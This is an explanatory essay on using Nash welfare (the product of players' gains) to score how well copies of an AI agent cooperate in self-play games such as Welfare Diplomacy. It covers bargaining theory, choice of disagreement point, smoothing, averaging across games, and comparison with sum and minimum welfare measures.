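# Nash Welfare as a Measure of Cooperation in Self-Play

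## What does it mean for an AI agent to cooperate with copies of itself?

Nash welfare measures how well a group of players does as a whole. It is the product of the players' gains, so it is zero if any one player gains nothing. Researchers in cooperative AI, a field concerned with helping people and machines improve their joint welfare, have used it to score how well an AI agent cooperates with itself. They have copies of the agent play every side of a game, then compute the Nash welfare of the result. The most explicit use of the idea is in *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), which rewrote the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that all seven players could do well at once, and then had language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) play every side.

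Cooperation between copies of an agent isn't automatic, because each copy plays for its own score. The copy playing France collects points for France, the copy playing Germany collects points for Germany, and neither sees the other's private reasoning. But the copies all make decisions in the same way, and Nash welfare measures how well the whole group does when every player decides that way.

### The terms, in one small game

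Most of the vocabulary can be explained with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell gives the first player's utility, then the second player's. Utility is the number a player tries to maximize. A policy is a player's rule for acting. Here it is a single choice, possibly a random one, but in a long game it has to cover every situation that could come up. A policy profile is the list of all the players' policies, and it determines each player's expected utility.

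If both players cooperate, either one could get 5 instead of 3 by switching to defection. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. A policy profile in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy is a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one in this game. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no player can do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation and the two outcomes in which only one player defects are Pareto-efficient, but mutual defection is not.

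The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict (each wants to be the one who gets 5). In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place such games in the broad middle of a range from pure common interest to pure conflict.

Self-play evaluates an agent by filling every seat in a game with copies of it, while cross-play puts different agents in the same game. In self-play, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in each seat, and one that always defects gets 1. When the two play each other, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. The two tests can therefore rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

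With language models, a copy usually means a separate run of the same model. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, used copies that shared no memory and could not communicate, and told each one that its counterparts were running the same model. Such copies can still act differently, because a model's output is partly random and different roles in a game may call for different moves. In Diplomacy, copies can also talk to each other.

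### Cooperation as a skill

Dafoe and colleagues describe a cooperation problem as one in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. They sort the capabilities that help into four groups. Agents need to understand one another's beliefs, incentives and likely behavior. They need to communicate, which is harder when an agent can gain by lying. They need to make commitments that others will believe. They also benefit from institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems.

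The prisoner's dilemma illustrates why commitment matters. If the first player can credibly promise to cooperate if and only if the second does, the second player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so self-interest favors cooperating. The ability to make such a promise and have it believed is a skill in the ordinary sense.

Mukobi and colleagues adopt this notion and define cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents achieve the goals they share with others. Examples include identifying a Pareto-efficient joint plan, designing a contract that gives everyone a reason to follow through, and settling a dispute over which efficient plan to choose. These skills are hard to observe directly, so they measure them by their result and count a group of agents as capable if it attains high social welfare. A social welfare function maps a policy profile to a single number for how good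 it is for the group, and they chose Nash welfare.

This is a practical step, but it mixes ability with inclination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and welfare on the board depends on both. An agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma gets the best possible result against its copy without any understanding, communication or commitment. To measure skill, a game has to make high welfare hard to reach through a tendency to cooperate alone.

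### Why a zero-sum game cannot measure it

In a zero-sum game, the players' utilities add up to the same total however the game ends. The total need not be zero, as when players divide a fixed pot of money. One player can gain only if another loses, so every outcome is Pareto-efficient. Dafoe and colleagues think of cooperation as reaching a mutually better outcome when a mutually worse one was possible. No outcome of a zero-sum game is worse for everyone than another, so the group as a whole has nothing to cooperate about.

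The usual measure of social welfare is the sum of utilities, which never changes in a constant-sum game. Sinishaw and colleagues excluded these games from their team scores for this reason. The product of utilities can still change. Two players who split a pot of 10 evenly have a product of 25, compared with 9 if they split it nine to one. But the product is higher only because the split is more even, and the players are no better off in total.

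Ordinary Diplomacy is a flawed test of cooperation because its players compete for shares of a fixed total. They form alliances, sometimes for years of game time, but each alliance gains at the expense of the players outside it, and a player who wants an outright win must eventually turn on its allies. Mukobi and colleagues therefore expect skilled players to put much of their effort into deception. Changing how draws are scored doesn't necessarily help. The website webDiplomacy uses two point systems, one that splits the pot equally among survivors and one that weights the shares by territory, but the pot is fixed in both.

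### The rules of Welfare Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, first published by Allan Calhamer in 1959, seven players each control a European great power before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centers, provinces that can each sustain one army or fleet. *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Wizards of the Coast, 2008) gives each power three centers and three units at the start, except Russia, which gets four of each. The other 12 centers start empty.

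A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. In each, players first negotiate, in secret if they like, and their promises aren't binding. Then they write their orders privately and reveal them all at once. All units are equally strong and only one can stand in a province, so an attacker needs support from a second unit to push out an unsupported defender. A single adjacent unit can move into an empty province. An adjustment that Mukobi and colleagues call Winter follows the Fall turn. Powers that have gained centers may then build units, and powers that have lost them must remove some. The first power to hold 18 centers wins.

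Welfare Diplomacy keeps Diplomacy's map, negotiation and combat. Each Winter, a power may disband as many units as it likes, and it then receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centers minus its remaining units. Points accumulate each year, and no one can take them away. The game ends on a fixed date, after ten years in most of the experiments. There is no winner, and each player's objective is to maximize its own total, regardless of how it ranks against the others.

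To see how this affects the incentives, suppose France takes two neutral centers in the first year, which gives it five, and the game lasts ten years.

| What France does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Years 4–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps five units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps three units | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Disbands everything; nobody attacks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| Disbands everything; loses two centers in year 2 and three in year 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

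Each unit lowers its owner's score by a point a year, so France should disband its units at once if it is sure its neighbors won't attack, but it may not be able to be sure. Suppose Germany also holds five centers, keeps five units, and is the one that takes France's five. It earns nothing in the first Winter, 2 points in the second with seven centers, and 5 in the third with ten. If it then disbands and nobody retaliates, it earns 10 points a year for seven years and finishes with 77. It would have finished with 50 if it had disarmed alongside France from the start. This kind of attack becomes easier as the other powers disarm, and the main deterrent is the prospect that they will rearm and punish it.

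Mukobi and colleagues asked for comments on the variant's rules in several online communities. The experienced Diplomacy players who responded thought it extremely unlikely that all seven powers would make an early agreement and stick to it, though this was an informed guess, since none of them had played the variant.

### Three criteria for a test of cooperation

Mukobi and colleagues designed these rules around three requirements for a benchmark environment.

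The first is that the game should allow significant global, rational cooperation. All players must be able to do better by working together, and each must have a selfish reason to go along. One way to make this precise is to require Nash equilibria that are worse for at least one player, and better for none, than some other Nash equilibrium in the same game. The cooperation must also be significant. Mukobi and colleagues considered ending ordinary Diplomacy on a fixed date and scoring each player by, for instance, the square root of its number of centers. That game would no longer be zero-sum, but they suspected that players could do well in it by taking the neutral centers and then sitting still, which requires less cooperation than disarming together on a schedule that tempts nobody to cheat.

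They proved that such schedules exist in a toy version of the game. Each player has one home center with a neutral center next to it, and the neutral centers all border one another. Every player takes its neutral center on the first turn, waits until an agreed Winter, and then disbands its units. If someone deviates, the others seize that player's centers. With six or more players, this is a Nash equilibrium for any agreed year except the third from last, when a player could take undefended centers before the others could respond. Disbanding earlier gives every player a higher score. In a ten-year game, each player ends with 20 points if all disband in the first Winter and 11 if they wait for the last. But earlier disbanding is also harder to sustain, because the players must be able to organize a punishment after they have given up their units.

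Skilled play should also favor cooperation among all the players over betrayal and over deals that benefit some at the expense of the rest. Language-model agents captured centers from one another much less often in Welfare Diplomacy than in ordinary Diplomacy. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the instructions for Welfare Diplomacy also told the agents that peaceful alliances might make disbanding worthwhile.

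Finally, the game should contain bargaining problems. These arise when several stable and efficient agreements are available, players disagree about which is best, and they end up worse off if they fail to agree. In a second toy game, two players border the same neutral center, but only one can have it. This creates two efficient equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. The real map also creates bargaining problems because its 34 centers don't divide evenly among seven powers. If six powers take five each, the seventh has to accept four.

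The proofs cover only the toy boards. For the full map, Mukobi and colleagues offer the existence of similar equilibria as a conjecture.

### Why researchers start with self-play

Cost is probably the strongest reason for using self-play. Most games in the 2023 experiments used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and Mukobi and colleagues could afford only five games per condition. The six models they tested can fill seven seats in 792 different combinations, even ignoring which model plays which country, and only six of those combinations are self-play.

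Even in smaller games, testing mixed groups takes many more games than self-play. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports experiments on five models in a six-player game about averting a shared loss. At each level of risk, self-play took five batches of ten games, one batch for each model. Testing every pair of models in every split, from one and five to five and one, takes fifty batches and still omits groups with three or more different models. Self-play can also be too expensive. Sinishaw and colleagues dropped their two strongest models from the team games because every trial needed between four and ten calls to a paid service.

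Self-play also means that researchers don't have to choose an agent's partners, because every partner is a copy of the agent. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested agents among unfamiliar co-players in simulated social situations. The organizers had to invent those co-players, including naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, and decide when the agent under test would be in the majority or the minority. Different co-players could have produced a different ranking.

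The situation is realistic. Sinishaw and colleagues point out that working systems often run several copies of one model side by side, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents will meet others very similar to themselves.

The last advantage of self-play is that the score can be attributed to a single agent. When a game between different agents goes badly, it can be hard to tell whether the agent under test provoked a fight, failed to prevent one, or was unlucky enough to play next to an aggressor. Smith and colleagues restricted how they mixed their populations partly so that they could assign credit properly. If seven copies of one model spend ten years fighting over the Balkans and finish with hardly any Welfare Points, the low score can't be attributed to any other agent.

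## How is Nash welfare calculated, and where does the formula come from?

A self-play game of Welfare Diplomacy ends with seven scores, one for each power, and Nash welfare turns them into a single number. Take each player's utility, subtract the level that counts as gaining nothing, and multiply the results:

Nash welfare = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

In a game with n players, player i has utility uᵢ and disagreement point dᵢ, the utility at which its gain is zero. Root Nash welfare is the nth root of the product of the players' gains, uᵢ − dᵢ.

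Suppose three players finish with utilities of 4, 2 and 1, and every disagreement point is zero. The product of their gains is 8 and its cube root is 2, while the ordinary average is 2.33. The cube root is the geometric mean of the gains, which equals the average when the gains are equal and is lower when they differ.

Taking the root makes the score easier to read without changing which of two outcomes scores higher, as long as both have the same number of players. If the powers split the Welfare Diplomacy map as evenly as possible and all disarm in the first Winter, six earn 5 Welfare Points a year and one earns 4. The product is 62,500, which is hard to interpret, but its seventh root is 4.84, close to the average of 4.86 points per power. Mukobi and colleagues report the root and use points per year as each power's utility. Using ten-year totals instead would make the root ten times as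 large and the product ten million times as large, but it would not change which of two ten-year games scored higher.

### Nash welfare and Nash equilibrium

Nash welfare and Nash equilibrium are both named after the mathematician John Nash, but a Nash equilibrium can have low Nash welfare. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and has a Nash welfare of 1 × 1 = 1, while mutual cooperation has 3 × 3 = 9.

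The label "Nash" on a chart is therefore worth checking. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of short two-player dilemmas for language models, defines a Nash social welfare based on the product, but its "Nash accuracy" is the rate at which models play an equilibrium. When its prisoner's dilemmas were reduced to bare payoffs, average Nash accuracy was about 0.91, meaning the models nearly always defected. A reader who mistook that figure for Nash welfare would wrongly conclude that the models usually cooperated.

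Equilibrium play can also be good for the group. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) counts missed Nash equilibria in a game where two players must decide, without talking, who gets each disk on a board. Any disagreement over a disk penalizes both players, and the equilibria are the outcomes with no disagreement, so missing fewer of them is a good result. The paper's other metric, social welfare, is the sum of the payoffs, so neither metric is Nash welfare.

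### Bill and Jack's barter

The product comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two people should expect to gain when they can help each other in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

In Nash's example, Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They have no money, so they can only swap. Each object has a utility for Bill and a utility for Jack. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets everything but the hat in return. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, and Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9.

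| Bargain | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash's solution | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| The same, but Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| The same as Nash's solution, but Bill also gives up the box | 8 | 6 | 48 |

No other swap or gamble between swaps gives a product as high as 60. Nash started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only the bargain with the highest product meets them all.

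### The four axioms

Textbooks usually list four conditions. Nash numbered three of them, and the fourth came from the notion of utility he took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They derived a person's utilities from choices between gambles, so the utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If u represents Bill's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash set the utility of the outcome without cooperation to 0 for both people, but the unit remained arbitrary.

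The solution therefore can't depend on the unit, a condition now known as scale invariance. If all of Jack's utilities are multiplied by ten, Nash's solution still has the larger product, 12 × 50 = 600, against 14 × 40 = 560 for the deal in which Bill keeps the ball. In general, replacing u with au + b also replaces d with ad + b, so the b cancels and the gain u − d becomes a(u − d). This multiplies every outcome's product by a, so their order stays the same. If the gains were added instead, the order could change. The deal in which Bill keeps the ball has the larger total on the original scale, 18 against 17, but the smaller one after the change to Jack's units, 54 against 62.

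Efficiency rules out any bargain if another available bargain is better for both people. For example, Bill and Jack can't end up with no trade, because both would prefer any swap in the table.

Symmetry requires that the two bargainers gain equally whenever swapping them leaves the set of possible gains unchanged. Nash interpreted this as equality of bargaining skill. If nothing in the situation distinguishes the bargainers, neither has any basis for getting more.

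The last axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Bill and Jack settle on Nash's solution, then learn that the box and the hat were never available for trade. This rules out some bargains, but not the one they chose, which left the box with Bill and the hat with Jack. The axiom requires them to choose it again.

Nash's proof uses all four axioms. He starts with the bargain that has the highest product of gains and rescales each person's gains so that this bargain gives each of them 1. For Bill and Jack, this means dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. After rescaling, no available bargain's gains add up to more than 2. For instance, the deal in which Bill keeps the ball gives 1.17 + 0.80 = 1.97. If some bargain did exceed 2, the two people could agree to a gamble that usually gave them the first bargain and occasionally the new one, and the product of their expected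 gains would be above 1. This contradicts the assumption that the first bargain had the highest product.

Adding imaginary bargains to the real ones can give a larger set that is symmetric between the two people and in which their gains still total at most 2. Efficiency and symmetry require the solution for this larger set to be the point where each person gains 1. That point is one of the real bargains, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the solution when the imaginary bargains are removed. By scale invariance, it remains the solution when the gains are converted back to their original units.

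Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of the four axioms. Suppose two people with equal claims are dividing 10 points, and the highest product gives them 5 each. If a new rule caps the second person at 5, Nash's solution stays the same because the even split is still possible, even though the most the second person could get has fallen to 5 while the first could still get 10. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could have gained. Under the cap, the first person gets 6.67 points and the second gets 3.33. Maximizing the product is therefore one defensible answer among several, and it depends on accepting Nash's axioms.

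### From a bargain to a ranking

Nash's theorem identifies one best bargain, but a benchmark has to compare outcomes that fall short of it, such as a mediocre game by one model and a poor game by another. The four axioms don't imply that a product of 48 is better than a product of 42.

Kaneko and Nakamura (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product to rank all alternatives for any number of people. They fixed an origin, an alternative that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, and asked how a society should rank the others by people's gains over it. Their conditions resemble Nash's. The ranking must respect unanimous preferences, it can't depend on which person receives which gain, and the comparison between two alternatives can't depend on what other alternatives are available. Only ranking by the product of the gains satisfies these conditions. Their theorem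 is a more direct precursor of the benchmark score than Nash's because it concerns how good an outcome is for a group, rather than what two negotiators will agree to.

Welfare Diplomacy also fits Nash's original setting poorly. He considered two people who can't affect each other's well-being without consent, but in Welfare Diplomacy a power can march an army into another's undefended supply center. His bargainers either reach a deal or get nothing from each other, whereas three of the seven powers can form an alliance and leave out the rest. A high Nash welfare therefore doesn't show that the players reached the agreement his theory predicts, only that the outcome was good for the group by a particular standard.

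Scale invariance is also less useful here than it was for Bill and Jack, because all seven powers collect Welfare Points, which are already a common unit. It is more helpful in GT-HarmBench, where a language model invented the payoffs for each story and nobody can say whether a 5 for one side is worth as much as a 5 for the other. Even there, it helps only with comparisons within a game. If one story has payoffs ten times as large as another's, its products will be a hundred times as large, and an average over both would mostly reflect the first. Cobben and colleagues avoid this by counting how often a model reaches the outcome with the highest welfare, instead of averaging the welfare.

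### Choosing the disagreement point

Changing the unit in which a player's utility is measured doesn't affect how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, but changing the disagreement point can. Suppose three players get 4, 2 and 1 in one outcome and 2, 2 and 1.9 in another. With disagreement points of 0, the first outcome ranks higher, because its product is 8 and the second's is 7.6. If the disagreement points are 1 and the utilities stay the same, the second ranks higher. The gains are then 3, 1 and 0 in the first outcome, for a product of 0, and 1, 1 and 0.9 in the second, for a product of 0.9.

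Nash set zero at the result of not cooperating, while Kaneko and Nakamura set it at a terrible state of affairs, which can be far from Nash's zero point.

Mukobi and colleagues set d = 0 for every power. A power earns 0 if it keeps a unit for every center it owns, every year, or if it loses all its centers before it has earned anything. It can't earn less than 0, because a power with more units than centers has to remove the extra ones before points are awarded, so no factor in the product can be negative.

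A power would not necessarily earn zero without cooperation. If each power could safely hold five centers with three units without any agreement, each would earn 2 points a year. With d = 0, root Nash welfare would be 2, and a reader might credit the agents with some cooperation. With d = 2, the payoff without agreement that Nash's definition calls for, it would be 0. Using d = 0 is practical because the rules alone determine it. What each power earns without cooperation would have to be estimated, and the estimate would depend on how well the agents defend themselves. If each model had its own disagreement point, comparing the models would be much harder.

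GT-HarmBench instead sets each player's disagreement point to the lowest payoff that player could get in the game. Cobben and colleagues chose this rule because their payoffs run from −10 to 10, and adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs shouldn't change which outcome counts as best. The lowest payoff shifts by the same amount as the others, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. This rule would also give a disagreement point of zero in Welfare Diplomacy, so the two benchmarks are more similar than their definitions make them seem.

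A weakness of this rule is that a very bad outcome can change the ranking even if nobody chooses it. Suppose two players could split things 6 and 1 or 3 and 3, and the lowest payoff for each, which serves as the disagreement point, is 0. The products are 6 and 9, so the even split ranks higher. Now add a possible outcome in which both get −10. The gains become 16 and 11 for the uneven split and 13 and 13 for the even one, so the products are 176 and 169, and the uneven split ranks higher. Independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent this, because that axiom assumes the disagreement point stays fixed when the set of options changes. The lower the disagreement points, the more closely ranking by the product resembles ranking by the sum.

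### Zeros, negative gains and smoothing

One zero makes the whole product zero, so a game in which six powers earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns 0 has the same Nash welfare as a game in which all seven earn 0. Mukobi and colleagues consider it desirable for a welfare function to rise whenever some player does better and none does worse. Nash welfare does this only when every player earns more than zero, because if one player earns zero, changes in what the others earn don't affect the score.

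The score also changes abruptly near zero. Suppose the seventh power earns one Welfare Point in ten years instead of none, or 0.1 points a year. Root Nash welfare then jumps from 0 to 2.86. The most even split of the map gives 4.84, so disbanding one unit in one Winter could account for more than half the range of the score.

Negative gains cause a worse problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each would like the other to swerve. Suppose a crash is worth −10 to each driver and a double swerve is worth 5. With disagreement points of 0, the crash has a product of 100 and the double swerve only 25, so the crash scores higher. GT-HarmBench's lowest-payoff rule prevents negative gains, but Nash's own choice of zero doesn't always. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a natural stand-in for the failure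 to cooperate and gives each player 1. A cooperator facing a defector gets 0, so its gain is −1. If the product is negative and the number of players is even, the root isn't a real number. This problem didn't arise for Nash, because neither of his bargainers would agree to a deal worse than no deal, but an evaluation has to score every outcome, including those deals.

A common way to handle zeros is to add a small constant to each gain before multiplying. Mukobi and colleagues did this in one set of experiments, which tested the effect of removing parts of the instructions. They wanted to tell apart values close to zero, and they describe the smoothing constant only as small. Smoothing does separate these values, but the size of the constant can decide the ranking. The table compares two imaginary seven-player games.

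| Constant added to each gain | Root Nash welfare when six powers earn 5 and one earns 0 | Root Nash welfare when all seven earn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.55 | 2.00 |

The game in which one power gets nothing scores higher with the largest constant and lower with the other two. Adding a constant is the same as lowering every disagreement point by that amount, so smoothing is a less visible way of choosing the zero point. Replacing negative gains with zero is equally arbitrary, because it treats a small loss the same as a ruinous one. It is more informative to publish the individual utilities, or at least the number of games in which some player gained nothing.

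### Averaging over games

Researchers run several games per model and average the results, and the score can depend on whether they average before or after calculating Nash welfare. Suppose two players finish one game with utilities of 4 and 0 and the next with 0 and 4. Each game has a Nash welfare of 0, so the average is also 0. Averaging each player's utility first gives 2 and 2, for a root Nash welfare of 2.

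A third method is to average the products and then take the root. The table shows all three, with disagreement points of 0.

| Results of the two games | Average of each game's root | Root of the average product | Root after averaging utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 4) and (0, 0) | 2 | 2.83 | 2 |

When gains are never negative, averaging each player's utility across games before computing root Nash welfare always gives a score at least as high as computing it for each game and averaging the results. The difference can be large. For example, an agent might play five games of Welfare Diplomacy in which six powers earn 5 points a year and one earns nothing, with a different power earning nothing each time. Each game scores 0, so the average is 0. If the utilities are averaged first, five powers average 4 points, the other two average 5, and root Nash welfare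 is 4.26.

Averaging utilities across games before calculating Nash welfare is closer to Nash's original theory. His bargainers can agree to toss a coin for who gains, and he counts this as fair if each side's expected gain is right. But averaged utilities don't distinguish a coin toss that both players agreed to from a war that either might have won. For a test of cooperation, scoring each game separately is safer, because it won't hide a pattern in which one player or the other loses badly in every game.

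It isn't clear which method produced the published Welfare Diplomacy scores. Mukobi and colleagues define uᵢ as player i's expected utility under a policy profile, which implies averaging over games before multiplying. But when they describe the experiments, they calculate uᵢ as a power's accumulated Welfare Points divided by the number of years elapsed, which gives a separate value for each game. They say they averaged each power's score over the five self-play games to measure exploitability, which is how much a player can gain by deviating, but they don't say this about Nash welfare. Only the code behind the scores could show which method they used. The two methods would give similar results if the same powers did well in every game, but one could give much higher figures than the other if the losers changed from game to game.

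## Why multiply utilities instead of adding them or taking the lowest?

Researchers can combine seven scores into one by multiplying them, adding them (the utilitarian measure of welfare), or taking the lowest (the egalitarian measure). The three measures can rank the same two games differently.

Suppose six powers in Welfare Diplomacy hold five centers each and keep no units. The seventh holds four centers and keeps three units because it doesn't trust its neighbors. The six each earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns 1. In another game the powers hold the same centers, but the six larger ones keep one unit each and the seventh keeps none, so all seven earn 4. The first game has the higher total, 31 points a year against 28, but the second has a higher minimum, 4 against 1, and a slightly higher product, 16,384 against 15,625.

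### One family of averages

All three measures are special cases of a formula called the power mean, which *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses to compare voting rules under different ideas of fairness:

Power mean = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The lower p is, the more the result depends on the players who did badly. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum if the number of players is fixed. The formula breaks down at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is root Nash welfare. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Here are the two games from above:

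| p | Measure | Six earn 5, one earns 1 | All seven earn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average (utilitarian) | 4.43 | 4 |
| 0.5 | | 4.24 | 4 |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash) | 3.97 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 3.18 | 4 |
| −∞ | Minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | 4 |

There are good reasons to stay within the family of power means. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that they are the only functions that satisfy seven particular axioms, and that a fairness axiom limits p to 1 or less. When p is below 1, moving utility from a better-off player to a worse-off one raises the score. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) notes an exception involving zero utilities. For example, if one player has 0, a transfer between two others leaves the product at 0.

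These results don't settle which p to use. Only the product is scale-invariant, but that matters little in Welfare Diplomacy, where all players collect the same kind of points.

### The case for each measure

The sum has the simplest justification. Suppose a copy of an agent doesn't know which of the seven powers it will play and has an equal chance of each. Its expected score is the average of the seven powers' scores, which is highest when their sum is highest. This argument is unusually strong in self-play, because the winners and losers are all copies of one agent.

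The sum also remains meaningful when some parties' gains are negative, while the product may not. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores negotiators by the parties' total gain over what they would get without negotiating. Some goals in these games have negative value for some parties, so a party can end up worse off.

The sum assumes that a point for one player is worth as much as a point for another. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) contrasts the sum with measures that are unaffected by changes of unit, which people usually defend by saying that utilities can't be compared between players. In Welfare Diplomacy, the assumption is fairly harmless because the players' utilities share a unit.

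The sum is seriously flawed as a measure of cooperation, though, because in a long game it barely distinguishes conquest from peace. Once the powers own all 34 centers, the points they earn each Winter add up to 34 minus the number of units on the board, whoever owns the centers. If France conquers the entire map and then disbands its army, the total is 34 points a year, or an average of 4.86 per power. The total and average are the same if the seven powers share the map and disarm together. France's war would lose some points, because conquest takes time and each unit subtracts a point, but this loss shrinks relative to the total as the game gets longer. Root Nash welfare is 0 for the conquest if any other power never earned a point, and 4.84 for a peace that divides the centers as evenly as possible.

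The minimum also reveals the conquest, and a group can't raise it by sacrificing its weakest member. This is why people associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. But it ignores everyone else. If six powers rise from 2 points to 5 while the seventh stays at 1, the minimum doesn't change. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts this insensitivity as a violation of Pareto optimality. A variant, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest player, then the third-lowest, and so on. It would reflect the improvement, but it would still rank seven powers at 1.1 above six at 5 and one at 1.

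The product is a compromise between the sum and the minimum. As long as nobody has zero, it rises when any player gains, and a gain of a given size raises it most when it goes to the player who has least. Maximizing the product also gives the worst-off some protection. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* proves, for a reinforcement-learning problem with n agents, that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each agent at least 1/n of what it would get under the policy with the highest minimum. If seven agents would each get 4 under the highest-minimum policy, this guarantees each of them only 0.57.

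### What a point is worth to each player

The logarithm of root Nash welfare is the average of the logarithms of the players' utilities. A small gain to player i therefore raises the root by approximately

gain × root / (n × uᵢ)

In the game where six powers earn 5 and one earns 1, the seventh root of the product is 3.97. It rises at a rate of 0.57 per point for the seventh power and 0.11 per point for any of the others, so a small gain counts five times as much for a power at 1 as for a power at 5. The average rises at 0.14 per point whichever power gains. The minimum rises at 1 per point for the seventh power and does not change when any other power gains.

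A utilitarian would object to this weighting because it can favor transfers that lower total utility. Suppose a power at 5 can give up a point to help the power at 1, but some of that point is lost in the transfer. The product rises as long as the recipient gains more than 0.25, because 4 × 1.25 equals 5 × 1, so nearly three-quarters of the point can be wasted. Taking the minimum allows even more waste, since it rises if the recipient gains anything at all.

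I think a benchmark can use the product of utilities as a diagnostic without treating it as a theory of what is good.

If the goal is to test whether an agent's cooperation extends to every power, a power stuck near zero is more informative than one that could have had slightly more. This argument doesn't establish that the outcome with the higher product is better.

The product weights each player's gain by its percentage size. In a seven-player game, a 10% gain for one player raises the product's seventh root by about 1.4%, whether that player started at 1 or at 5. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) note in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that, when goods can be divided into fractions, switching from the division with the highest product to any other brings percentage gains that add up to no more than the percentage losses. Researchers who study computer networks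 call this proportional fairness.

### Average times evenness

Root Nash welfare combines how much the players gained with how equally they gained it, and simple arithmetic separates the two:

Root Nash welfare = average gain × evenness

Evenness here is the root divided by the average. It is 1 when all the gains are equal and lower otherwise. One minus evenness is the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality, with its parameter set to 1.

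Atkinson compared the average income in a society with what *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls the "equally distributed equivalent", the income that would produce the same social welfare if everyone had it. Root Nash welfare has the same interpretation. A score of 3.97 means the outcome was as good, by this standard, as one in which every power earned 3.97.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses the same split to adjust its Human Development Index for inequality. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Nepal has a life expectancy index of 0.775 and an Atkinson index of 0.150 for length of life, so its adjusted life expectancy index is 0.775 × (1 − 0.150) = 0.659.

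The split is especially useful when one player has almost nothing. In the table below, six powers earn 3.5 points a year and only the seventh power's score changes.

| Seventh power's points per year | Average | Evenness | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.01 | 0.70 | 2.11 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 0.86 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.93 | 2.93 |
| 3.5 | 3.50 | 1 | 3.50 |

The first step, a single Welfare Point in ten years, raises the root 60% of the way from 0 to 3.5. The average barely moves, so almost all of the increase comes from greater evenness.

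A very different game could also have a root of about 2.11. If all seven powers earn 2.1 each, the root is 2.1 and evenness is 1. Those agents treated each other equally but kept too many units or left centers unclaimed, while the agents in the table's second row did well except that they shut out one power. The root alone doesn't distinguish these two problems.

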